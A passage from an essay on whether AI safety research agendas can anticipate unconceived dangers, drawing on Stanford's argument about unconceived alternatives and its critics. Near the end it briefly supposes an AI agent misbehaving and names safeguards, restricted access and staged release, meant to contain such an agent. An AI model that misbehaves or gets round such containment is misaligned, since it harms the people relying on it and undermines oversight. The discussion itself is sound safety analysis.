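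The same is true of agendas. The formula for comparing an omitted problem with an included one requires a probability for each, and nobody can assign a probability to a danger that nobody has described. The estimate from two overlapping lists also fails, because it counts only dangers that at least some people can think of.

Michael Devitt and other philosophers reply that researchers now have better instruments and methods and far more colleagues, so the failures of Darwin's time are weak evidence about the present. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for large grants have made scientists more conservative, and so less likely to explore strange alternatives. AI safety researchers face some of the same pressures, since a few companies and funders employ or support many of the people who write the field's agendas. A fund that looks for underrated areas, as UK AISI's does, is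 a sensible countermeasure, though the institute can only choose among areas that somebody has proposed.

A more practical reply is that Stanford's argument is about when to believe a theory, and researchers can write an agenda without believing that its list of dangers is complete. They can also reduce some dangers without having thought of them. Keeping an agent away from passwords it doesn't need limits the damage it can do, whatever makes it misbehave, and releasing a system in stages gives people time to notice problems that nobody predicted. Shah and colleagues propose both kinds of safeguard. These safeguards fail against a danger that arrives all at once or that nobody recognises as harm, and harm related to the moral status of AI systems could easily go unrecognised.
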